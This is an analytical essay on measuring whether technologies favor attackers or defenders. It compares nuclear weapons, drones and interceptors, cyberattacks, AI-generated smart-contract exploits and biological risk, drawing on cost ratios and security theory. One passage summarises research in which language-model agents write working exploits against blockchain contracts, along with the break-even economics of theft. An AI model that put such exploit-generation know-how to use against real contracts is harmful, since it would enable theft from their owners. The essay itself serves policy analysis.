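# Measuring whether a technology favors attackers or defenders: nuclear, biological, cyber and internet technologies compared

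## What it means for a technology to favor attackers

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and defending against it. Political scientists developed the concept to explain wars between states, and writers on security now apply it to computer networks, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). They often use it to argue that some technologies make attack or misuse easier than protection.

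Contagious disease is a common example. Once released, a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to detect the outbreak and then vaccinate and treat very large numbers of people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls this an asymmetry between attack and defense and expects much of the damage to happen before any response. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defenders could keep up if they invest properly.

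Whether a technology favors attackers or defenders matters for policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends spreading a technology widely if it can do both good and harm but favors defense, and restricting it if it favors offense and could do catastrophic harm. Applying this rule requires knowing what "favors" means.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that some weapons help the invader predates the academic theory. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with making a more coherent case for it in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too, even if nobody wanted a fight. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage, because a state can then make itself considerably safer while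 taking little security from others. If offense has the advantage, a state that only wants to keep what it has may need to behave like an aggressor.

Jervis defined an offensive advantage narrowly, to mean that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. He split the balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack. Jervis expected the spending question to matter most for arms races and the timing question to matter most in a crisis, when fear of a surprise attack can itself start a war.

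His account of 1914 illustrates the timing component. The generals of the great powers believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so each had a reason to hurry. They overestimated the power of the offensive, as trenches and machine guns soon showed. The admirals saw no such advantage in moving first. They knew that submarines, mines and coastal fortifications protected a fleet in its bases, so each navy prepared to defend itself.

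Most later analysts kept the money component and neglected first-strike advantage. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that first-strike advantage should be a separate concept, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) agree in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They also describe how the concept of offense-defense balance broadened. The earliest writers discussed only capturing land by defeating an army, but by the 2010s there was a whole literature on the "cyber offense-defense balance".

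Other writers have since extended the term further beyond warfare. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies it to individual pieces of knowledge and asks whether publishing them helps attackers or defenders more. Its cases include research on viruses and a 2003 paper that showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) treats society as a whole as the party at risk, rather than one of two opponents.

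People say a technology favors attackers in more situations than Jervis's theory covers. His predictions about arms races and preemptive war concern states that fear each other, either of which might attack. Saying that master-key research favors burglars is a claim about cost and opportunity. Jervis's conclusions about war don't follow from it, because a burglar and a landlord are not in a security dilemma.

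### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who calls a technology good for attackers may be answering any of these questions:

1. When two prepared sides meet, which of them prevails?
2. How many actors can afford to do serious harm at all?
3. Who gains by striking first?

Jervis's money component concerns the contest between prepared sides, and his timing component concerns first strikes. He had less reason to ask how many actors could attack, since he was writing mostly about states with armies. That question became pressing when people began to worry about technologies that can be used without an army. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Amodei quotes, wrote around 2000 that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be "widely within reach of individuals or small groups."

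Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* distinguishes the danger of wide access, such as do-it-yourself biology that lets anybody with basic training kill millions, from the danger of an arms race in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage. The outline *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom* gives his labels for these as "easy nukes" and "safe first strike". Keeping a technology away from amateurs would help against easy nukes, but not when two great powers each fear that the other will strike first.

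For nuclear weapons, the answers differ widely. In a contest between prepared sides, the attacker's missiles get through. The United States tried to change that with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War program to intercept incoming missiles, but *Superintelligence Strategy* recounts that an impermeable shield proved unfeasible despite heavy spending. Judged only by whether a shield is possible, nuclear weapons strongly favor attackers. But very few actors can build them, for the reasons Joy gave, and a first strike gains nothing as long as the victim keeps enough protected missiles to destroy the attacker in return. Jervis therefore judged that, for the security of the two states, the nuclear standoff is equivalent to a world in which defense has the advantage.

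Even the incentive to strike first depends on engineering. A country is tempted to fire its missiles early if the enemy could destroy them on the ground, but putting them in hardened silos removes that temptation.

Cyberattack is almost the opposite case. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, observes that people with very little technical skill can already use existing attack tools, though advanced operations still take teams and infrastructure. A defender who has warning can often disable an attack quickly, so the attacker has a reason to use it early and by surprise. Scholars have debated for decades which side has the advantage when both are prepared, and according to Lohn they lean toward offense but have not reached a consensus.

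### For which objective, in which conflict, between whom

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because each balance applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They point out that histories of how "the" balance has shifted over the centuries are mostly about European states trying to capture territory.

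Whether nuclear weapons favor attackers depends on the attacker's aim. They favor an attacker who wants to destroy cities, but they favor the defender when the attacker wants to disarm it. Jervis thought a state could offset its enemy's spending on a disarming strike by spending much less to protect its own missiles.

A 2026 essay from The Course Correct uses a hypothetical example with three countries. It defines the balance between attack and defense as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's cost, so a ratio above one favors defense.

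| Attacker | Defender | Objective | Attacker's cost : defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countryland | Nationplace, which is mountainous | Half the territory | 3:1 |
| Countryland | Nationplace | All the territory | 1:1 |
| Countryland | Stateground, which is exposed | Invasion | 1:2 |
| Nationplace | Countryland | Half the territory | 1:6 |

The technology is the same in every row. The objective matters because Nationplace can hold half its land cheaply in the mountains but has too few people to hold all of it. The roles matter too, since Countryland spends three times as much as Nationplace when Countryland attacks and six times as much when it defends. Attacking is therefore its less bad option, even though it is a poor attacker. These figures are made up and prove nothing about real armies, but they show that a ratio is nearly meaningless unless the objective and the parties are stated.

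There is some similar evidence from real contests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in attack-and-defense games, in which each side tries to break into the other's machines while keeping its own services running. Whether attackers and defenders had different success rates depended on what counted as a successful defense. Under stricter definitions, which also required defenders to keep their services available, the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. This does not prove that the two sides were equal, and a game with shared rules leaves out many of the burdens on a hospital or a power company.

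The balance depends at least as much on who is attacking and who is defending. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), drawing on the scholar Rebecca Slayton, ties the cyber balance to the cost of building and running capable organizations, which falls unevenly. Well-resourced defenders may gain from the same AI models that leave weaker organizations and states further behind. Lohn distinguishes six kinds of attacker, including nation-states, thrill seekers and insiders, and several kinds of defender, and expects AI to affect them differently. Whether AI favors a criminal gang can therefore depend on whether the gang is attacking a small firm or a large bank.

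### One term, many meanings

Lohn reviewed the cyber literature and found nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. He also found that the term "offense-defense balance" refers to quite different outcomes.

Some authors judge whether a technology favors attackers by stability, meaning how strong the incentive to attack is. Others compare spending, and treat higher spending by defenders than by attackers as a sign of offensive advantage. That measure is unreliable, since published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. A third group looks at damage, and by this measure cyberattacks have caused substantial financial losses but limited military effects. Favoring attackers can also mean enabling coercion, where a small state gains influence because it can threaten the many digital targets of a more advanced one. It can also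 mean inconvenience, in which case having to remember thirty passwords is a sign that the balance favors offense too much.

These meanings can lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Lohn describes how cyber operations may work as a "pressure release valve", making serious attacks less likely while increasing the aggressor's influence. This effect favors defense if judged by stability, but offense if judged by coercion.

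He concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that it is more useful to ask which side a new development helps than which side has the advantage now. Asking about the change also avoids an ambiguity in "favors", which can mean that attack is cheaper than defense or only that attack has become cheaper than it used to be. Some critics want to discard the concept of an offense-defense balance entirely because, they say, cyber offense and defense use the same tools. Lohn thinks they overstate the overlap. Both sides look for flaws in software, but some actions serve only one side, such as requiring a second login step for defense or wiping a computer's boot record for attack.

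### Technologies with thousands of uses

The trouble grows with the breadth of the technology. A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends with much the same equipment, knowledge or skill. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The two properties are separate. A program that scans software for flaws is dual-use but not general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such a program may also help malicious actors find a way in. Here one can at least sensibly compare the people repairing the software with the people attacking it.

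For a general-purpose technology there are thousands of such comparisons, each with its own objective and parties. An AI system can therefore favor offense in one domain and defense in another at the same time, according to Corsi and colleagues. They say that which side it favors depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, though they also think harmful applications are often easier to build than protective ones.

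Averaging across a technology's uses can favor either offense or defense, depending on the type of average. The Course Correct tries this with two of its imaginary conflicts, one at 3:1 in favor of defense and one, involving biological weapons, at 1:50 in favor of offense. The geometric mean is the square root of 3 × 0.02, or roughly 1:4, which clearly favors offense. The arithmetic mean is about 1.5:1, which favors defense. The facts don't determine which average to use, or whether a conflict that could kill millions should count for more than one over a border, and the essay leaves the method of aggregation open.

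A general verdict about a technology can rest on evidence from only a few fields. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that AI is often offense-dominant, and supports this with two fields of use, engineered pathogens and critical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more careful on this point because it ties its claim to a specific field, which makes the claim possible to check. It cites one study suggesting that offense has the advantage in biosecurity, and adds that AI may increase that advantage.

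To check whether a technology favors attackers, analysts can break the question into quantities that they estimate for one use of the technology at a time. The quantities below are more relevant to the contest between prepared sides and to the number of capable actors than to first strikes.

1. The cost ratio between the two sides, for instance what one more successful attack costs the attacker against what it costs the defender to cancel it.
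2. The cost of entry: everything an actor must spend or obtain before a first working capability exists.
3. The cost of replication, meaning the cost of each further copy or use after that.
4. The scale of output, or how much harm one actor can cause, by one large event or by many small ones.
5. The defender's burden: what it takes to protect everyone whom one cheap attack could reach.
6. The effect of growing investment by both sides, which may help the attacker at first and the defender later.
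7. The speed with which defenses reach the people who need them.

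## Cost ratios between attack and defense

The usual way to quantify the offense-defense balance is to compare what the two sides spend. In 1995 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined the balance as "the offense/defense investment ratio required for the offensive state to achieve victory," in a passage that Garfinkel and Dafoe quote. If a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defense, the balance is 3:1.

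Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 definition is similar to Lynn-Jones's, but it allows the ratio to change with the size of the defense. They divide "the cost of the forces the attacker requires to take territory" by "the cost of the forces the defender has deployed." Lynn-Jones's wording implies that one ratio holds at every level of spending, so if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, it must need $6 million to beat a $2 million defense. Under Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, the larger defense might require a ratio of 4:1, or only 2:1.

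### Ratios that change with spending

Both definitions treat victory as all-or-nothing, and as certain once the attacker has spent enough. This doesn't suit cases such as a series of cyberattacks on another country's infrastructure, which might partly succeed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success could mean the area of land captured, its economic value, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Investment could mean dollars, military capability or the welfare each side gives up. Dollars are easier to measure, but lost welfare is often what matters for strategy.

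They build two metrics from this function:

- **Ratio-for-success** is D divided by the smallest A for which F(A, D) = s, where s is some chosen level of success. It answers the question of what spending ratio would let the attacker expect that much success.
- **Success-from-a-ratio** is F(D/r, D). It answers the question of how well the attacker can expect to do when the defender spends r times as much as the attacker.

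The ratio-for-success divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, so Lynn-Jones's 3:1 ratio of attacker to defender spending becomes one third. Garfinkel and Dafoe chose this direction so that a rise in the number would mean a shift toward offense. Most other cost ratios run the opposite way, so the two are easy to confuse.

A simple model of missile defense, which they take from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress, shows how the metrics behave. The attacker fires A missiles, and the defender divides D interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets through has a chance Q of hitting the target. Then:

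expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose that interceptors work half the time and that every missile that gets through hits. Several combinations then produce the same 2.5 expected hits:

| Missiles (A) | Interceptors (D) | Expected hits | Ratio-for-success (D/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 60 | 2.5 | 3 |

When the number of missiles doubles, the defender can keep the number of hits the same only by halving each missile's chance of getting through, which takes one more interceptor per missile. The ratio-for-success therefore rises from 1 to 3 as both sides spend more, so no single number of the kind Lynn-Jones had in mind can describe the contest. Success-from-a-ratio also shifts toward the attacker. With two interceptors per missile, 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits on average and 20 produce 5. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, by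 contrast, greater spending by both sides eventually favors the defender.

### What one more warhead costs

A defender deciding whether to buy more interceptors needs to know what the next ones will achieve, which the cost-exchange ratio measures. The ratio is the attacker's cost of adding one more unit of successful attack, divided by the defender's cost of cancelling it, so a ratio below one favors the attacker. In the table above, an attacker that goes from 10 missiles to 20 forces the defender to add 40 interceptors, or four for each new missile, even though the defender ends up with only three per missile overall. If a missile costs the same as an interceptor, the cost-exchange ratio is 1:4.

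American planners worked out this idea in the late 1950s, during an argument over Nike Zeus, an Army interceptor meant to shoot down Soviet intercontinental missiles. The Air Force pointed out that if a Zeus cost as much as a missile, the Soviets could exhaust the defense by building a few more missiles, and a missile looked cheaper than a Zeus. The Air Force had lost funding for its own missile defense project, and Defense Secretary Neil McElroy suspected that its criticism came from resentment. But when he asked the president's science advisers for a second opinion, they largely agreed with the Air Force.

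The defender's costs ran so high partly because the attacker chooses the target. Suppose a new warhead costs $10 million, an interceptor costs $1 million, and two interceptors are enough to stop the warhead. If the defender knew where the warhead was going, it could stop it for $2 million, a ratio of 5:1 in the defender's favor. Now suppose the defender has to protect 25 cities that are too far apart to share interceptors. It doesn't know which city the warhead will strike until the warhead shows up on radar, so it needs two more interceptors at every city, for a total of $50 million. With the same weapons at the same prices, the ratio is now 5:1 in the attacker's favor.

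The Army faced a similar problem with Nike-X, the successor to Zeus, which used a fast, short-range interceptor called Sprint. Its planners assumed that the Soviets would aim two warheads at each target and send nine decoys with each warhead. Radar would then show 20 objects, and at two Sprints per object, the Army would need 40 Sprints to protect one target. The Army judged this a good bargain, given the cost of a Sprint relative to a Soviet missile.

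Glenn Kent, an Air Force general reviewing the study, asked who had the last move, and the answer was the Soviets. Once they had seen where the Sprint interceptors were, they could skip the defended cities and hit the next ones on their list, or leave the smaller cities alone and send enough warheads at the big ones to overwhelm their defenses. Either way they could do enormous damage without spending more, and the Americans would not know in advance which plan they had picked.

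Kent found a way to handle this in a 1957 paper by Robert Prim and Thornton Read of Bell Labs. Prim–Read theory is a method for distributing a fixed number of interceptors to minimize the damage, whatever the attacker does. It relies on diminishing returns. If an interceptor works half the time, the first one over a city raises the city's chance of surviving a single warhead from zero to 50 percent, while the second raises it only to 75 percent. The second interceptor would do more good over an undefended city, unless the first city is worth more than twice as much. Planners keep moving interceptors in this way until the ratio of value to defense cost is roughly the same for every defended target. Targets worth less than the interceptors they would need get none. An attacker that then shifts warheads from one city to break through at another lowers the total damage.

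Prim–Read gives the defender the best result for its money, and Kent used it to find out how good that result was. To keep 90 percent of Americans alive, the United States would have had to spend about $17 billion for every $10 billion that the Soviets spent on missiles. Analysts then realized that the official exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble was unrealistic, and the corrected ratio was closer to six to one. A less ambitious goal was cheaper but hard to justify publicly. Robert McNamara, by then defense secretary, told Kent that critics would sum up a plan under which 70 percent survived as "Only 60 million dead." McNamara turned against large-scale missile defense, and the same reasoning helped lead to the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limiting such systems. By then a single missile could carry several warheads to different targets, which made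 the ratio much worse for defenders.

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, used the ratio as a test in 1985. He said that a missile defense was worth deploying only if it worked, could survive an attack on itself, and was cheaper at the margin than the missiles needed to overcome it. If it was not cheaper, the other side would have good reason to build more missiles. Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative hoped that weapons in orbit could meet the cost condition by destroying each missile before it released its many warheads. But a weapon in orbit is usually over the wrong part of the Earth, so the defender would have needed many of them to keep one within range.

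### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

The best-known cost ratio today involves the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran launched large numbers of Shaheds at targets around the Gulf. By mid-March the United States and its allies had intercepted more than 1,600 drones and missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026). They mostly used Patriot interceptors, which cost about $3 million each, roughly 60 times the price of a Shahed (about $50,000).

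That suggests a ratio of 1:60 if the defender fires one interceptor per drone. Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* notes that military protocol calls for firing at least two, which makes the ratio 1:120.

The price of a Shahed drone is also less certain than most news reports suggest. Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026) argues that the usual range of $20,000 to $50,000 is too high, partly because an American drone modeled on the Shahed costs $35,000 and manufacturing is much cheaper in Iran. A basic tractor costs about five times as much to make in the United States as a similar one in Iran, and applying the same discount to the American drone gives about $7,000 for a Shahed. An academic in Tehran passed on an even lower figure of about $4,000, which the magazine could not verify. The tractor comparison is rough, since a drone contains electronics that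 may not be discounted as much in Iran. But it is at least based on production costs, and none of the public estimates seem to come from a breakdown of the parts in an Iranian-made drone.

Ukraine has lowered the defender's cost by building small drones that intercept Shaheds. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, puts their price at $1,000 each. In WHMI's *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses, Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*, the Ukrainian nonprofit Wild Hornets says its Sting interceptor costs $1,400 and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the defender sends another Sting after each miss, the average cost is about $1,560 per drone destroyed.

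| Assumed cost of a Shahed | Against two Patriot interceptors ($6 million) | Against Stings ($1,560 per drone destroyed) |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1:120 | 32:1 |
| $20,000 | 1:300 | 13:1 |
| $7,000 | 1:857 | 4.5:1 |
| $4,000 | 1:1,500 | 2.6:1 |

The attacker's cost comes first in each ratio. The choice of interceptor changes which side the ratio favors, whereas uncertainty about the Shahed's price moves the ratio more than tenfold without changing the side it favors. The Sting figures come from the maker and understate the cost of defense, because they leave out the radars, other sensors and crews that an interceptor drone depends on. If interceptors were somewhat more expensive, the ratio could also favor the attacker. Stephen N R, in *Iran war’s new defence lesson*, describes a race in the United States and India to build interceptors for $5,000, which is more than the lowest estimate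 of a Shahed's cost.

Kallenborn argues in *Swords and Shields* that a defensive autonomous weapon will probably cost less than an offensive one, because it doesn't have to travel far and can be designed for ground its owner already knows. He doesn't treat this as settled, since cheap drones can also swamp air defenses and clear the way for manned aircraft.

Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes how Ukraine linked its interceptors to radar, cameras, and microphones that pick up the Geran-2's piston engine. Automated guidance took over near the target, so operators needed little skill. The older Gerans stopped being effective, and Russia responded by fielding jet-powered models. The first flew at 300 to 350 kilometers per hour, about twice as fast as its predecessor, but had a shorter range and a smaller warhead. Much of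 this account comes from Ukrainian intelligence agencies, which have an interest in the story, but wreckage and video broadly support it.

The jet-powered drones get past most of the defenses that Ukraine built against the older ones, but they cost several times as much. Ukraine can build interceptors fast enough to catch them, but doing so on a large scale could cost billions. Ukraine's cheap interceptor made Russia give up its cheapest weapon but did not win the contest, and both sides are now paying more. Because these costs change as each side adapts, any cost ratio for drones should be reported with its date.

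### When the defender earns only a bounty

Attackers and defenders sometimes face the same costs but very different incentives. One example is smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. Someone who finds a flaw in one can often steal what it holds. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) introduces A1, a system that lets a language model read a contract's code, write an attack and test it on a copy of the blockchain. On 36 contracts that real attackers had already robbed, A1 produced working attacks for 26, worth up to $9.33 million in total.

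They then ask what happens if attackers and defenders both have such a tool. Each scan costs c, a fraction ρ of contracts have a flaw worth stealing from, and each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. An attacker who wins takes the full value V. A defender who wins reports the flaw and collects a bounty, a fraction b of V. The expected profit per scan is:

- for the attacker, ρV/2 − c
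- for the defender, ρbV/2 − c

If scans cost $3 each, one contract in 1,000 is flawed and the bounty is 10 percent, the attacker breaks even when the value that can be stolen is V = 2 × $3 ÷ 0.001 = $6,000. The defender, who earns only the bounty, breaks even at $60,000. Reinvesting the proceeds widens the gap, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the bounty on the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

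The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough. Gervais and Zhou report elsewhere in the paper that their best model cost an average of $3.59 per run, which would raise the thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000. They also assume that one side or the other always finds the flaw, although the same model succeeded in only 54 percent of its runs. Correcting these inputs would change both thresholds by the same proportion. The tenfold gap between them comes entirely from the 10 percent bounty, so it would be the same if humans did the scanning.

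The "defender" in this model is a bounty hunter with no money in the contract, whereas the owner could lose the full V. The owner can also scan the contract before putting it online, before attackers can compete to find the flaw. If an attacker would otherwise be certain to find it, the paper's numbers imply that this scan is worthwhile once the contract holds $3,000, half the attacker's threshold. The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that bounties alone will pay for enough scanning, but it doesn't show that AI favors theft over protection. Gervais and Zhou's remedies are bounties close to the full value at risk, or a tenfold fall in the cost of defense.

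A separate experiment gives some idea of how realistic the inputs are. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran AI agents on copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Scanning each contract once with GPT-5 cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 per contract, and found two flaws. Each flaw therefore cost $1,738 to find and would have earned an attacker $1,847 on average, a profit of $109. A 10 percent bounty would have paid about $185 per flaw. The rate of one flaw in about 1,400 contracts is close to Gervais and Zhou's one in 1,000, but two flaws are too few to estimate a rate reliably. Both flaws were real, and an attacker exploited one of them four days after the agents found it, taking about $1,000.

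The cost of a successful attack in these tests fell quickly, as the amount of text a model had to process per successful attack dropped by 70 percent across four generations of Anthropic's models. Cheaper scans lower the break-even point by the same proportion for thieves and bounty hunters, so more contracts become worth robbing, but the ratio between the two break-even points stays at ten to one.

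### What the ratio leaves out

A cost ratio compares the price of a weapon with the price of what stops it, but leaves out the value of what the weapon would have destroyed. In Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, the US Army air defense officer Peter Mitchell argues that it is more important to compare the interceptor's cost with the value of what it protects. He puts the price of a current Patriot interceptor at $4 million and that of a destroyer at $2.5 billion. At those prices, firing two interceptors makes sense if it lowers the chance of losing the ship by more than about a third of a percentage point, whether the incoming drone cost $50,000 or $4,000.

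Attackers also have to weigh the cost of a strike against the value of the target. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that Russia spends about $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for each target it hits, or ten drones at $35,000 each. That cost is easier to justify if the target is a power station than if it is a shed.

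Mitchell's argument explains why a commander should fire, but a defender can run out of interceptors even when each shot is worth its price. He accepts that using a Patriot interceptor on a $500 drone is unsustainable, and his case is strongest for ballistic missiles, which no cheap weapon can stop. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*. If Patriots alone had made the 1,600 interceptions in the Gulf, at two missiles each, they would have used up more than five years of production in a little over two weeks.

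A defender can also run short of interceptors when the cost ratio favors it. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* finds that Ukraine kept a favorable cost-exchange ratio while Russia often lost more than 75 percent of its drones. But Russia raised its launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, and Ukraine used up much of its stock of expensive Western interceptors. Ukraine came to rely more on jamming, which makes drones miss without using up a missile each time.

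Each side's budget also matters. At a ratio of 1:6, a defender with ten times the attacker's budget can match everything the attacker builds, but one with twice the budget can't. Comparing budgets in dollars is difficult because exchange rates can be misleading. Correcting the ruble's exchange rate raised Kent's estimate from 1.7 to 6, and dollar prices for Iran's drones may be similarly misleading because its currency has lost so much value. Phenomenal World suggests looking at factory capacity instead. A Shahed takes about as much labor and material as a basic tractor, and one Iranian company makes 35,000 tractors a year.

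Deterrence is even harder to include in a cost ratio. Mitchell notes that enemy bombers stay away from American bases because air defenses would shoot them down, and an attack that never happens doesn't appear in a cost comparison. This is a fair criticism of the ratio, but it is hard to test because bombers might stay away for other reasons. The ratio also leaves out the threat of retaliation, which protects nuclear-armed states from each other even if they have no interceptors.

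### Whether an offensive advantage makes everyone worse off

Even an accurate cost ratio doesn't show whether a shift toward offense is harmful. The traditional view, following Jervis, is that such a shift is harmful. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the relationship is U-shaped. In their model, states are best off when defense has a large advantage, worst off somewhere in the middle, and better off again when offense has a very large advantage.

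The model has two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning a war, and one parameter raises the attacker's chance for any given level of arms. The winner takes the loser's resources and never has to arm again, because it has no rival left. The loser gets nothing from then on.

When defense has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so states at peace spend little on arms. As offense improves, each state needs more arms to deter the other. This leaves less for consumption and investment, so both states become poorer even though they aren't fighting. Eventually deterrence fails and they go to war. Past that point, a greater offensive advantage makes the war less costly for two reasons. Extra arms make the most difference when attacker and defender are evenly matched, so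 states spend less on them as the advantage grows. Wars also end sooner, because attacks are less likely to end in stalemate.

The model also includes a case in which the offense-defense balance doesn't matter. Neither state will attack, even if victory is certain, when

c > i/2 + δ(μ + a)

Here c is the cost of the war, i is the value of the issues in dispute, μ is the value of the other state's territory, a is spending on arms, and δ is the weight that states give to the future. The right-hand side is the winner's gain, which consists of the half of the disputed issues it didn't already have, plus the territory and the savings on arms in later years. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons can make c large enough to satisfy this condition if each side can strike back and credibly threaten to do so.

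Bressler and colleagues' historical examples include Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until new technology and military organization let three of them conquer and hold large areas. Japan was then unified and had more than 250 years of peace. In China, the state of Qin ended a similar period by conquering its rivals in nine years. Both cases come from wars that ended in unification, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. Bressler and colleagues also list six invasions whose planners expected a quick victory but got years of attrition, including Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's on Iran in 1980. Leaders have often overestimated the offense, so a state that believes it is on the far side of the U may be at the bottom. They add that states would do better to unite by agreement than by conquest.

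The improvement in welfare at the offensive end depends on assuming that a war eliminates one side for good. That can happen between two kingdoms, but not when a thief empties a smart contract or a criminal gang breaks into a hospital's network, because the victim and everyone else still need protection the next day. The model also defines welfare as the payoffs of the two states and doesn't separately count the people who die while one conquers the other.

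## Cost of entry: what a first working capability requires

A cost ratio compares two sides that can already fight. The cost of entry determines how many actors gain that ability, and money is only one part of it.

| Component | What it covers | How far money can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Wages, equipment, premises | – |
| Controlled materials | Inputs that governments license, guard or track | Only if somebody will sell illegally |
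| Explicit knowledge | What papers, patents and manuals contain | Almost entirely, and much of it is free |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical skill learned by doing | By hiring people who have it, any of whom may talk |
| Time | Months or years of trial and error | Partly, by running several attempts at once |
| Risk of being caught | The chance that somebody notices before the work is finished | Partly, but secrecy slows the work |

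An actor needs enough of each of the first five components at the same time. If x is how much of a component the actor has and r is how much the project requires, then

progress = min(x₁/r₁, x₂/r₂, x₃/r₃, x₄/r₄, x₅/r₅)

and nothing works until this number reaches 1. An actor with ten times the money it needs but a tenth of the controlled material is at 0.1, and doubling its budget leaves it there. The scarcest component sets the barrier. The formula is too strict, since a rich actor can hire a skilled one or pay a smuggler, but that only moves the barrier to whichever component money buys least easily.

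The risk of being caught, by contrast, builds up over time. A project with a 2 percent chance of discovery each month has a 78 percent chance of staying hidden for a year, but only a 48 percent chance for three years. Anything that shortens the work therefore also lowers the attacker's risk of being caught.

In 2017 the national security analyst Greg Allen put prices on the means of mass destruction in a "mass destruction cost curve." Prices like these are a poor summary of the cost of entry when the scarcest component isn't for sale. Instead of prices, Del Castello and Willis (2025), in *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities*, used experts' ratings of how mature eight biotechnologies were to assess how much easier it was becoming for non-state groups to create a biological agent.

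### Nuclear weapons and the need for material

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of that went to the two sites that made fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

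Design knowledge soon became even less of an obstacle. In the mid-1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. Within about three years they had a credible design. The exercise did not include obtaining the fissile material, which would have been the hard part.

Uranium enrichment plants need specialized parts from abroad and years of construction, which gives foreign intelligence agencies many chances to notice them. Libya paid a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan for enrichment equipment and weapon plans. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying some of the equipment, and Libya gave up the program two months later without having made a usable amount of enriched uranium. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and in 2009 the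 American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it.

North Korea has nuclear weapons, though it is much poorer than many private companies. Other countries knew about its program and failed to stop it. A rich private group would have no territory of its own where it could continue after the police found out, so the risk of discovery is a much higher barrier for it than for a state.

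The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even with free technical help, a would-be nuclear power would still have to pay for the physical work of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. This is right for an actor that has to make its own material, but one that steals finished material avoids most of that cost. The barrier therefore depends on how well governments guard their stocks as well as on physics.

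### If nuclear weapons were easy

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard it would be to produce one. In the "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom removes only the material barrier and asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the energy of the atom at home with ordinary materials.

His argument has four premises:

1. The technology lets one person, or a very small group, destroy something like a city.
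2. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody condemns.
3. No world government or similar arrangement can make all countries adopt the same controls.
4. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual."

He concludes that if all four premises hold, the devastation of civilization is extremely likely. The fourth premise can hold even if very few people would use such a weapon. One in ten million would still be about 800 people in a world of eight billion.

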